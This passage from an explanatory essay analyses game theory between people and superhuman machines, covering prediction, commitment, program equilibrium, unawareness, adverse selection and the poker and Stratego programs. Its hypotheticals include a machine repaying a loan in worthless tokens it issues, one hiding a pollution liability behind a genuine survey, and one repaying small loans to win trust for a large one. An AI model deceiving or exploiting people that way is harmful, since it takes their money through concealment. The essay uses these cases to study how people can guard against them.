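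The proof does work against a machine that never randomizes. If the human knows that the machine will stop at move 7, she stops at move 6 and gets 8, while the machine gets 5. The proof would also work if she could read the machine's random numbers as well as its program. The theorem might therefore hold with a stronger version of Access, or with a different game. Ismail acknowledges that the proof depends on the centipede game, but thinks it could extend to other games in which cooperation is important.

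### Assumptions that do no work

The counterexample uses the 2022 definition of "outperform", which compares the payoffs from the strategies the players actually choose. Under the 2023 definition, one player outperforms another if some strategy would put her ahead, whether or not she chooses it. Step 5 then holds in the counterexample, because the human could finish ahead by stopping early. But this definition also makes two of the other assumptions unnecessary.

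Suppose the human always stops at her first turn, and the machine, when it moves first, stops at move 1 with probability q. When she moves first, she gets 2 and the machine gets 1. When she moves second, she expects q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 3q, and the machine expects 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Over the two games, she gets 6 − 3q and the machine gets 2 + q, so she is ahead unless q is 1. If q is 1, the machine gets only 2 when it moves first, which is too little to be superhuman. So under the revised definition, no machine could be superhuman, even if the human were irrational and couldn't read its strategy.

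This undermines the claim that any three of the assumptions are consistent. One would normally show consistency by constructing an example that satisfies all the assumptions in the set. Ismail instead explains why the proof would fail if one assumption were dropped. Without Access, the human might respond to a false belief about the machine. Without Rationality, she might choose badly. Without Strategic Unpredictability, the machine might be able to program her brain, predict her choice and best-respond to it. These are good reasons to expect an advanced machine to do well, but they don't show that a machine could meet the paper's definition of "superhuman".

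The proof works without Strategic Unpredictability. It uses Strategic Unpredictability only in step 4, to ensure that the two strategies are not best responses to each other, and that already follows from the fact that the game would otherwise end at move 1.

It also fits badly with Rationality and Access. A machine that knows its own strategy and the human's payoffs can calculate her best response, and if she has only one, it can predict what she will do. She can prove the prediction wrong only by choosing something worse for herself. In the 12-move game, her rationality alone makes her predictable, so the machine needs no information about her personality or her past.

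### A readable strategy is a commitment

The machine in the 12-move game benefits because the human can read its strategy. She keeps passing because she can see that it will stop with a probability of only 0.6. If she couldn't see this, she might stop first, fearing that it would stop at its next turn. A strategy that the other player can read and its owner can't change is a commitment like those of the leader described earlier.

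A machine that maximized only its own payoff would instead commit to passing until its last turn and randomizing only there. The table compares the two strategies, assuming the same 0.6 chance of stopping and a human who best-responds.

| Machine's role | When it randomizes | Machine gets | Human gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves first | From move 7 | 9.06 | 8.31 |
| Moves first | Only at move 11 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
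| Moves second | From move 6 | 9.22 | 6.32 |
| Moves second | Only at move 12 | 13.6 | 12.2 |

Under backward induction, the machine, which moves first, would have earned 2 and the human would have earned 1. By waiting, the machine earns about 4.5 and the human earns almost 5, which leaves the machine slightly behind instead of slightly ahead.

A player in a general-sum game tries to maximize her own payoff, not her lead over the other player. The lead also depends on the arbitrary scales of their utilities. Multiplying all the human's payoffs by ten would leave her preferences unchanged but put her ahead in every row of the table. Ismail's definition of "outperform" makes sense if the payoffs are money, but then a rational player need not maximize them.

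These problems weaken the policy advice Ismail drew from the theorem. In 2022 he recommended strictly regulating digital copies of the human brain, banning AI from access to the brain, and making AI research widely or even publicly accessible. The milder 2023 version recommends controlling access to "specific human data", to keep people unpredictable, and giving selected policymakers and researchers access to research on superhuman machines. Both recommendations may have merit, but the theorem gives them little support.

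Controlling data may make people harder to predict in many situations, but it can't hide a choice that follows from their payoffs and rationality. Ismail also suggests that if the brain works on quantum principles, the impossibility of copying an unknown quantum state might protect it from perfect prediction. But the 12-move game shows that a predictor doesn't always need an exact copy.

The theorem assumes that the human can read the machine's strategy at every move of every game. Letting a few researchers study the machine provides far less access than that. Even full access can hurt the human in a general-sum game. In Chicken, for example, it lets the machine credibly commit to driving on.

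### When both players can read each other

Players who can read each other's strategies can solve some problems that better reasoning can't. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds, each with $10,000 to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If neither cares about the other's town, these are the payoffs in thousands, with Fund 1's first:

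| | Fund 2: climate | Fund 2: streets |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1: climate | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| Fund 1: streets | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cleaning streets takes the place of confessing.

Now suppose each fund leaves the decision to a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before deciding. The funds now choose programs instead of choosing directly how to spend their money, and a Nash equilibrium of this new game is called a program equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed it in 2004, and Ariel Rubinstein, R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described similar ideas earlier. The simplest cooperative program gives to the climate if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise cleans streets.

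If both funds submit this program, each gets 40. If one fund switches to any other program, the codes no longer match, so the other fund's program cleans streets and the fund that switched gets at most 30. Neither fund can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

The program compares text, so it doesn't have to predict anything. If each program instead began by running the other to see what it would do, neither would ever finish. Comparing text is fragile, though, because two programs with the same behaviour but slightly different code would fail to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that real funds would probably need different code for their different causes.

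One solution is a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A simpler one, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, cooperates immediately with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but each program has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain therefore ends eventually, after 100 levels on average, and every earlier program copies that cooperation.

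A fund can't profit by exploiting this program. If its own program gives to the climate with probability c, the other gives with probability 0.01 + 0.99c. The fund's expected payoff is then

30(1 − c) + 20c + 20(0.01 + 0.99c) = 30.2 + 9.8c

which is highest when c is 1. The fund does best by always cooperating, and unlike the text-comparing program, this one will cooperate with any program that does so.

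But mutual reading doesn't determine how the players share the gains. Suppose both funds submit a program that, when it meets an exact copy, spends all of Fund 2's money on the climate but only 60% of Fund 1's. If the codes differ, it spends everything on streets. The copies match, so Fund 1 gets 44 and Fund 2 gets 32. Fund 2 would get at most 30 with any other program, so this arrangement is also an equilibrium. Two programs that always clean streets are in equilibrium too. Players still have to agree on a program, and a player who can commit to one first has the leader's advantage.

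A person has no source code to show a machine. She could appoint a program to act for her, but she would still have to choose it well. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, program equilibrium requires the people who choose the programs to be rational and doesn't explain how an agent should reason for itself.

### Perfect prediction

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, asks what players would do if everyone could always predict everyone else. To find a best response, a player normally asks what she would get if she changed her strategy while the others kept theirs. Fourny drops the assumption that the others would keep theirs, because if the player had chosen differently, they would have predicted it and might have chosen differently themselves.

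Fourny assumes that in every possible world, all players are rational and predict one another correctly. These assumptions rule out outcomes in rounds. Each round eliminates every outcome that gives some player less than she could have guaranteed by choosing another strategy. The players then recalculate their guarantees, counting only the outcomes that remain.

In the robbers' Prisoner's Dilemma, each robber can guarantee a payoff of 2 by confessing. This rules out the two outcomes in which only one confesses, because the one who refuses would get 0. The only remaining outcome in which a robber refuses is the one where both refuse, so refusing now guarantees 3. This rules out both confessing, which would give each only 2, and leaves only the outcome where both refuse. Players who reason this way cooperate even if they are not copies of each other.

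The method also works in games where the players' positions differ, such as this example from Fourny.

| | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Row E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Row F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium without randomizing is (F, C), where the row player plays F and gets 5, and the column player plays C and gets 6. The row player can guarantee 5 by playing F, and the column player can guarantee 3 by playing C. Only three outcomes give both players at least these amounts: (D, A), (F, B) and (F, C). If only these outcomes are possible, the row player can guarantee 6 by playing D, and the column player can guarantee 8 by playing A. Only (D, A) gives both players at least these new amounts, and both do better there than in the Nash equilibrium.

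Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive in a game where players don't randomize and are never indifferent between two outcomes. If one does survive, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In some games, such as Chicken, no outcome survives. Each driver can guarantee a payoff of 2 by swerving, which rules out the crash. With the crash ruled out, if one driver drives on, the other must swerve, so driving on now appears to guarantee 4. Both drivers can make this argument, but no outcome gives 4 to both. Perfect prediction by both players therefore can't settle who should swerve.

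Dekel and Gul's objection to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma applies here too, unless each choice would actually change if the other did, as it would between programs that can read each other's code. Fourny adds that players need only believe that they predict one another. That belief is enough to explain why some people cooperate, but a robber who wrongly believes that her partner foresees her choice will refuse to confess, and may serve ten years while he goes free.

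### When only the machine can predict

If the machine can predict the person but she can't predict it, the effect depends on the game and on what she knows. Prediction alone changes nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the machine should confess whatever it predicts she will do. Prediction becomes powerful when the machine can also commit to a rule for responding to what it predicts.

Suppose the machine commits to refusing if it predicts that the person will refuse, and to confessing otherwise. She knows this and knows that its predictions are right with probability a, whatever she chooses. She expects 3a from refusing and 2a + 4(1 − a) = 4 − 2a from confessing, so refusing is better for her if a is above 0.8. Imperfect prediction can therefore make cooperation worthwhile, but only if the machine's commitment is binding. Once it has predicted that she will refuse, it would get 4 by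 confessing and only 3 by refusing.

The machine can also use its commitment to take most of the gains. Suppose its predictions are always right, and it commits to refusing only 70% of the time when it predicts that she will refuse. She then expects 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from refusing and 2 from confessing, so she still refuses. The machine expects 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. She gets only 0.1 more than her security level of 2, even though she knows the machine's strategy. To get better terms, she would have to make a binding commitment before the machine does.

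Telling people what a machine predicts can also make the prediction false. Fourny contrasts this with the weather, which doesn't change in response to a forecast. If police announced where they expected burglaries, burglars could go elsewhere. An announced prediction can be reliable only if people who have heard it still have reason to act as predicted. In the coordination game at the start, Ann and Bob would still have reason to follow the prediction "Ann will go up and Bob will go left." In matching pennies, if the prediction were "the matcher will show heads," her opponent would show tails, and she would then want to switch.

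A machine may not need to predict a person's choices if it can learn how she responds to its choices. Chasnov and Ratliff (2025), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested three learning algorithms that played general-sum games with people. The algorithms led to different equilibria. In an earlier version of this work, Chasnov (2023) reported that one algorithm could steer play to the machine's optimum, even though the people were responding optimally to the costs they perceived. These experiments let the machine and the person adapt to each other repeatedly, so they are weaker evidence about games that people play only once.

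## How should a person choose when the opponent's moves cannot be foreseen?

A player can choose a best response only if she has some belief about what the other player will do. Against a much stronger opponent, she may have little to base that belief on. The opponent may make moves whose purpose she can't see, or moves she has never thought of. In some games she can still choose sensibly, because one of her strategies is good whatever the opponent does. In others she may be able to predict the result, which can help her decide whether to play.

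### Predicting the result but not the moves

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the 1990s. Its programmers could not have predicted all its moves unaided, because anyone who could do that could have played just as well by making the same moves. But they knew it would try to win and was good at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this state "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a greater-than-human mind, and an editor rejected the work because he thought nobody could do it.

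As a chess program gets stronger, a person becomes less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. The Arbital article *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to separate these two beliefs. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a person assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

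She should also react differently to a surprising move depending on which opponent makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, so her position is probably worse than she thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. She can't work out how each game would end from the probabilities of the moves, as a player with unlimited computing power could, so her belief about the result has to come from what she knows about her opponent's skill.

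That belief gives her a reason not to bet on the game, but it doesn't help her choose a move. It also requires her to know what the opponent wants. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict the arrival because he knows where his friend is trying to go. A person who doesn't know a machine's payoffs can't predict the outcome this way.

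Skill must also be able to affect the result. The research group AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, in which uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks that the ball hits, so a superhuman player would have no advantage in betting on where the ball goes next. Superhuman skill also gives no advantage in games so simple that people already know how to play them perfectly. Anyone who has mastered tic-tac-toe, for example, can draw against any opponent.

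### Rational players who never learn to predict each other

An opponent can be unpredictable without being superior. Suppose two equally rational people play matching pennies every day for small prizes, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. It seems that each should eventually learn at least how likely the other is to show heads.

Suppose the matcher gets 1.1 when both coins show heads, 1 when both show tails, and −1 when they differ. If she thinks her opponent will show heads with probability h, she expects 1.1h − (1 − h) = 2.1h − 1 from heads and 1 − 2h from tails. These are equal only if h is 20/41, or about 48.8%. If her prediction differs even slightly from this, she strictly prefers one side and shows it for certain.

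Her prediction is very unlikely to be exactly 20/41. Only a finite number of histories are possible after any given number of days, so her way of learning can produce only a finite number of predictions. Her payoffs could have been any numbers within some range, so the probability that they make her exactly indifferent at any of those predictions is zero. The same is true of her opponent, so both choose a side every day without randomizing. At least one of them must be predicting badly, because if both predicted well, she would match his coin and he would avoid matching hers, which is impossible.

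This argument, originally from the economist James Jordan, covers only players who ignore the future. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) extended it to players who plan ahead. They start with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all of their moves. Then they change each payoff once, before play begins, by a small random amount. Each player learns only her own payoffs. Both players maximize their expected payoffs given their predictions, value later payoffs less than earlier ones, and learn only from the moves they observe.

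Under these assumptions, for almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play doesn't settle close to a Nash equilibrium. Better learning methods don't help, because the theorem covers every method that uses only observed moves. In the published version, Foster and Young specify that some predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". For finite games in general, with normally distributed payoffs, they proved only that this failure has a positive probability.

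An earlier result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer seems to suggest the opposite. They proved that players learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. John Nachbar objected that this condition is hard to meet. For example, each player in the daily game might believe that the other is tossing a biased coin and try to learn the bias. But players with this belief show a definite side each day instead of tossing a coin, so each is wrong about the other.

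Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule out that a machine could predict a person if it knew her payoffs and how she learned, because the players in the theorem lack that knowledge. A player who can't predict the opponent also doesn't have to lose much. If the random changes to the payoffs are never larger than 0.1, either player can guarantee an average of at least −0.1 a round by tossing a fair coin to choose each move.

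### Moves that one player has never thought of

Foster and Young's players know which moves are possible. Halpern and Rêgo (2007) drop that assumption in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. Their examples include customers who don't know they can file a complaint and armies facing a technology they have never heard of.

In one simple game, the first player can stop, which gives each player 1, or pass to the second player, who then has two moves. One gives the first player 0 and the second player 2, and the other gives both more than 1. If the first player doesn't know that the better move exists, she stops, and both get less than that move would have given them.

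Unawareness can also make a player too bold. Suppose a machine asks Ann to lend it $100. She thinks it can repay her on time or late, with interest either way. But the contract doesn't specify a currency, so the machine can also repay her in worthless tokens that it issues. The table shows each player's gain or loss in dollars, with Ann's first.

| | Machine: repays on time | Machine: repays late | Machine: repays in tokens |
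|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: lends | 20, 10 | 5, 25 | −100, 130 |
| Ann: keeps her money | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ann sees only the first two columns. In that game, she gains at least $5 by lending, and lending is better than keeping her money whatever the machine does, so it is her best response to any belief she could have. An extremely cautious player who assumes that the machine will do its worst would also lend. But in the real game the machine repays in tokens, and she loses $100.

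In Halpern and Rêgo's version of equilibrium, each player has a separate strategy for every game she might take to be the real one, and each strategy must be a best response within that game. Ann's lending fits this definition because in her two-column game she expects the machine to repay late and gain $25. The machine's use of tokens also fits because tokens are its best response in the three-column game. Halpern and Rêgo proved that such an equilibrium always exists, but it does not protect a player who is wrong about the game.

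A person may suspect that she has overlooked something without knowing what. Halpern and Rêgo represent this by adding a "virtual move" to her picture of the game, with her best guess at its payoffs. They compare this to a chess program that looks a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the position. Suppose Ann thinks that, with probability v, the machine has a hidden move that would cost her $100, and that it would use the move if it could. Lending is then worth 5(1 − v) − 100v = 5 − 105v, so she should lend only if v is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. She has little evidence for estimating v, but she now knows how confident she needs to be. Such a suspicion can also be a reason to postpone a decision, in case the missing move comes to light, or to seek peace with an enemy who may have an unknown weapon.

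Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it a probability of zero. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows why with an example about advice. A decision maker must choose policy 0 or policy 1. An expert knows which is right and recommends one. Both lose 1 if the decision maker chooses the wrong policy, and the expert loses a further 10 if he lies, so he has no reason to lie.

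Suppose an adviser recommends policy 1. If the decision maker has considered the circumstances that favour policy 1 but given them zero probability, she will realize she was wrong and follow his advice. If she has never conceived of such circumstances, she can only conclude that he has behaved irrationally, and she chooses policy 0. She might also invent a false explanation, such as that his interests are opposed to hers, and reject good advice because of it. A person given baffling advice by a much better-informed machine could make either mistake.

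Heifetz and colleagues also doubt that equilibrium suits these games. Players might reach an equilibrium by learning or by prior agreement, but discovering a new move is by definition a surprise. Once it happens, the players may have no convention for how to continue.

### Why an offer is evidence

When a machine offers someone a deal, she learns that the machine prefers the deal to no deal. If it knows more than she does about what she would get, the offer itself should affect what she thinks the deal is worth.

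Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a strong version of this point, now known as the no-trade theorem. Risk-averse traders begin with an allocation that, given their initial beliefs, nobody can improve for one trader without harming another. They then receive private information. They can never agree to trade, even if this information leads them to value the goods differently.

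To see why, suppose they did agree, so that it was common knowledge that both expected to gain. Both would then gain on average, judged by their initial beliefs, across all the circumstances in which this could be common knowledge. They could therefore have made themselves better off by agreeing beforehand to trade in exactly those circumstances. But the original allocation was assumed to leave no room for such an improvement.

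The theorem assumes a common prior, so that the traders' beliefs differ only because their information does. *Learning and belief based trade* questions whether traders who are still learning share a common prior or are in equilibrium. The theorem also covers only trade based on information. People often trade because they want different things, and then both can gain by moving away from the starting allocation.

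Even when it does, superior information can prevent a trade. Suppose a machine owns a mine that is worth $0, $40,000 or $80,000 to it, with equal probability, and it knows which. Whatever the mine is worth to the machine, it is worth 50% more to a person who knows only the probabilities. The mine is worth $60,000 to her on average, but she would lose money on average by offering $40,000, because the machine won't sell a mine worth $80,000 to it for that price. The table assumes that the machine sells whenever it doesn't lose by selling.

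| Price | What the mine may be worth to a machine willing to sell | Average worth to the buyer | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | $0 | −$20,000 |
| $40,000 | $0 or $40,000 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |
| $80,000 | $0, $40,000 or $80,000 | $60,000 | −$20,000 |

She also loses money on average at every other price above zero. The machine only has to know what the mine is worth and refuse to sell at a loss. It doesn't have to lie or even be especially intelligent. Economists call this adverse selection, because the mines the machine will sell at a given price are worse than average. In this example, she could expect to profit only if the mine were worth more than twice as much to her as to the machine. So someone who can't check what the other side knows needs a strong reason of her own for wanting the deal.

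She can make this inference only if she can imagine what the other side might know. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, found that when players can be unaware of some possibilities, a common prior no longer always rules out trade based on information. Suppose a house is worth $100,000 to anyone who knows nothing special about it. The owner knows of a flood risk and values the house at $90,000, but has never imagined a railway coming to town. The buyer knows about the railway and values the house at $110,000, but has never considered floods. Both are pleased to trade at $100,000, and each thinks the other is indifferent. Heifetz and colleagues also proved that, even with unawareness, the players can't have common certainty that both strictly prefer to trade.

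### Limits of computation

Milgrom and Stokey's traders have different information. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) instead gives both players the same information and limits their computing power. Each player commits at the start to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats. Greater computing power allows a longer cycle, and at first Li and Deng require each player's cycle to be exactly as long as its power allows.

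One example is a version of matching pennies in which the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. The matcher repeats heads, tails. Her opponent repeats heads, tails, tails. Over six rounds, every move in her cycle meets every move in his exactly once, so she can't aim a particular move at one of his. She can change only how often she shows each side. She wins half the rounds and could win two-thirds by always showing tails, a gain of 1/6. With longer cycles, both players can get closer to equal proportions of heads and tails, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

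If their cycles have the same length, each move in her cycle always meets the same move in his. One of them wins no more than half the rounds and could win them all by choosing a different sequence, which would raise that player's share of wins by at least 1/2. This is true however long the cycles are, so the two never approach equilibrium.

Li and Deng's main theorem covers two players whose power grows without limit while the relative difference between them disappears. Such players can reach equilibrium in every finite game if and only if their cycle lengths always differ from some point on. Li and Deng interpret a failure to reach equilibrium as "trade", because some player always has a reason to change strategy. On this reading, identical AI systems trade and slightly different ones don't, contrary to the usual view that trade comes from differences between traders.

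The result changes if players may use cycles shorter than their maximum. In matching pennies, one of the players can then always change strategy and win at least an additional 1/3 of the rounds, however unequal their power. If the player with the longer cycle wins less than two-thirds of the rounds, she can switch to a cycle as long as her opponent's and win every round. If she wins two-thirds or more, he can reverse all his moves and win at least two-thirds himself.

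These results don't contradict Milgrom and Stokey, because "trade" here doesn't involve exchanging anything. They also depend on players who cannot randomize. If both could toss coins, matching pennies would have its usual equilibrium. The main theorem is about nearly equal players, so it is more relevant to markets where similar AI systems deal with one another than to a person facing a superhuman machine.

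### What a person can still rely on

A player with a dominant strategy, such as confessing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, doesn't need to predict the other player's choice, as long as that choice doesn't depend on her own. If she has no dominant strategy, she can still choose the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff, called her security level, and she needs to know only her own payoffs to find it.

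Both methods assume that Ann knows every move that could affect her, and both would have led her to lend. She can protect herself better by limiting the possible results than by trying to list every trick. Suppose a bank guarantees that she will get back at least $100 in dollars. Then she can't lose, even if she never thinks of tokens, as long as the machine can't interfere with the bank. The rules of chess protect a beginner in a similar way. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. She couldn't be so sure of a machine that could act outside the game.

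The buyer can also use claims that she can check. Suppose the machine can show her a reliable survey of the mine. If the mine is worth $80,000 to the machine, it will show the survey to get a better price. A mine offered without a survey is then worth at most $40,000, so a machine with a $40,000 mine has a reason to show its survey too. The buyer can therefore conclude that a mine offered without a survey is worthless. She has to be able to verify the survey, but she doesn't have to trust the machine or understand how it thinks.

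This reasoning works only if the buyer knows what to ask for. In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper found that disclosure unravels in this way among cautious players who are fully aware, but may not when some are unaware. If the mine comes with liability for polluted water and the buyer has never considered that possibility, the machine can show her an excellent survey of the ore without mentioning the liability.

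Another of their examples, from the 2012 paper, shows that a player can infer the other's move from an option she passed up, but only if he knows she had it. Two friends each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. The first would get 3 if both went to Bach and 1 if both went to Stravinsky. The second would rather go to a Mozart concert in a distant town, whatever the first does, but he can get there only if she gives him her car. If she did, both would go to Mozart and she would get 2. When she keeps the car, he can infer that she hopes for more than 2 and must be going to Bach, so he goes there too. If the Mozart concert were instead in their own town but he had never heard of it, he could infer nothing from her not mentioning it and would have to guess between Bach and Stravinsky.

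If a person can neither limit the possible results nor check the important claims, she can refuse to play. That is Ann's safest choice in the loan game, where keeping her money guarantees 0. But refusal is another move with its own payoff, and sometimes it isn't available, as when a driver in Chicken is already heading towards the other car.

### What caution costs

In a zero-sum game, a player usually loses little by refusing to play against a stronger opponent, because anything the opponent would gain has to come from the weaker player. In a general-sum game, both players can lose a great deal if one refuses. Without a survey, the buyer should refuse to buy the mine at any price above zero. But a sale would have created $20,000 of value if the mine was worth $40,000 to the machine, and $40,000 if it was worth $80,000. On average, the two of them together lose $20,000 because she refuses.

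In the six-move centipede game, caution also means giving up a chance at a larger payoff. Player 1 guarantees herself 2 by stopping at once, while passing risks leaving her with 1. But if the machine waited until the last move to stop, she could get 5 by passing every time.

Ann could lend the machine $10 instead of $100. If all the payoffs shrink in proportion, she has less to lose, but the loan is still worthwhile only if the chance of a hidden move is below 1/21. She may also hope to learn from the result. However, a machine that plans ahead has a reason to repay small loans until she trusts it with a large one, so repayment of small loans is weak evidence that it would repay a large one.

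Checking the machine's claims can recover much more of the lost value, and the machine benefits too. If the machine can prove that its mine is worth $80,000 to it, and therefore $120,000 to the buyer, they can agree on $100,000 and each gain $20,000. Without proof, it can't sell the mine to a careful buyer. A machine that wants to trade with cautious people therefore has its own reason to make its claims easy to check.

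## Should a superhuman player treat people as rational?

A machine that plays far better than people still needs an assumption about how well they will play. If it prepares for a perfect opponent, a person can do little to hurt it, but it may miss most of the gains available from that person's mistakes. If it tries to exploit the mistakes, it gains more, provided that it has judged the person correctly and they don't change how they play. Programs that prepare for strong opponents have beaten the best human players at poker and Stratego. The same approach works badly in chess when the machine starts without its queen, and in games where players gain by coordinating.

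### Rock-paper-scissors against someone who likes rock

Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors takes one point from the loser, and a tie leaves the scores unchanged. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move a third of the time. But the human player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

Suppose a person playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win scored as 1, a loss as -1 and a tie as 0. A machine that chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability averages 0 against her, as it would against anyone. If it always plays paper, it wins half the rounds and loses a quarter of them, for an average of 0.25. But if she notices and switches to scissors, the machine loses every round.

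The machine can also compromise. McCracken and Bowling's *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* calls a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below a safe value, which here is 0. If the machine accepts an expected loss of up to 0.1 a round, its best strategy is to keep rock at a third and move 0.1 of probability from scissors to paper.

| Machine plays rock, paper, scissors | Average against the person who likes rock | Worst average against anyone |
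|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 33%, 43%, 23% | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 33%, 67%, 0% | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.25 | −1 |

Always playing paper could lose more than it could gain, so the machine needs to be fairly sure that its opponent really favors rock. If there is a probability q that she is only pretending and will switch to scissors, always playing paper earns 0.25(1 − q) − q on average, or 0.25 − 1.25q, which is positive only if q is below 20%.

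A person playing rock-paper-scissors can pretend to favor rock without lowering her expected score, because every move does equally well against a machine that plays all three equally often. If she plays rock half the time, it takes about 32 rounds for the preference to stand out from chance by two standard errors. Once the machine responds by always playing paper, she could switch to scissors and win a point a round until it detected the change.

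### Why caution wins at poker

The equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal probability, only breaks even on average, but a similar approach beats poker professionals. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain why in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. In a two-player zero-sum game where the players take turns in each seat, equilibrium play can't lose on average. In a complicated game it usually wins too, because opponents make moves that lose against it.

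A fourth move, feather, would have this effect in rock-paper-scissors if it tied with rock and lost to paper and scissors. Against a machine that mixes equally among the original three moves, feather loses two-thirds of the time and never wins. Someone who plays it in one round out of ten therefore loses about 0.07 a round on average, even if the machine never detects the habit.

Libratus, a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, won this way. In January 2017 it beat four professionals over a combined 120,000 hands, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where its developers worked. The game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve, so Libratus first computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version. During play, it computed a more detailed strategy for the situations that arose.

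Libratus did learn from its opponents, but only about weaknesses in its own strategy. Sandholm's *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* describes how the professionals looked for bet sizes that the simplified game had left out and that the program handled badly. Libratus used their discoveries to repair those parts of its strategy and move closer to equilibrium. Sandholm contrasts this with modelling an opponent, which tends to leave a program open to exploitation in return.

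Libratus could safely depart from its original strategy in one way. If an opponent's mistake earlier in a hand had lost him something, the program could give back up to that amount against other cards he might hold and still do no worse than planned. The same idea allows some safe exploitation in the game with the feather. Each time the person plays feather, the machine gains 2/3 on average, which it can risk on an attempt to exploit her. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors never produces such a surplus, so trying to exploit an opponent there always risks a loss.

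The guarantee no longer holds with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which several people each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many of them. If each player separately works out an equilibrium and takes a place in it, the players are unlikely to end up evenly spaced.

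For six-player poker, Brown and Sandholm therefore gave up on equilibrium and tried to beat people instead. Their program, Pluribus, learned by playing against copies of itself, without using any human games. When it looked ahead, it allowed for each player to continue with any of four strategies, including one with more folding and one with more raising. This discouraged it from choosing a strategy that worked against only one kind of opponent. Over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, Pluribus won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands, with a standard error of 25. (The big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes.) It never adapted to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm noted that existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games.

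### How Ataraxos uses its opponent's moves

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces and try to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. For years, the best human players were better than the best programs.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, a program that overtook them. *Nature* published the work in its issue of 1 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. In July 2025, Ataraxos had played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. The games were spread over three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to prepare between them. He received a fee, plus $100 for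 each win and $50 for each draw. He also knew the program wouldn't adapt to him, so any weakness he found would still be there in the next game.

Ataraxos makes limited use of its opponent's moves. Before each of its own moves, a neural network uses the game so far to generate likely identities for the hidden pieces. The program then plays out each candidate move many times, using its own strategy for both sides, and shifts probability towards the moves that turn out well. The network learned from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so the program drew the same conclusions from Niemeijer's moves as if a copy of itself had made them. It did not model how he in particular played, and it started every game with the same strategy.

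Ataraxos guesses its opponent's hidden pieces as if the opponent were another Ataraxos, which isn't quite the same as assuming perfect rationality. The approximation seems to have been good enough. In Sokota and colleagues' tests, Ataraxos's Elo rating fell only from 2218 to 2148 when they replaced these guesses with ones suited to an opponent who moves at random. A 70-point difference means the stronger player should score about 60%, although the researchers warn that Elo ratings are an imperfect measure of skill in Stratego.

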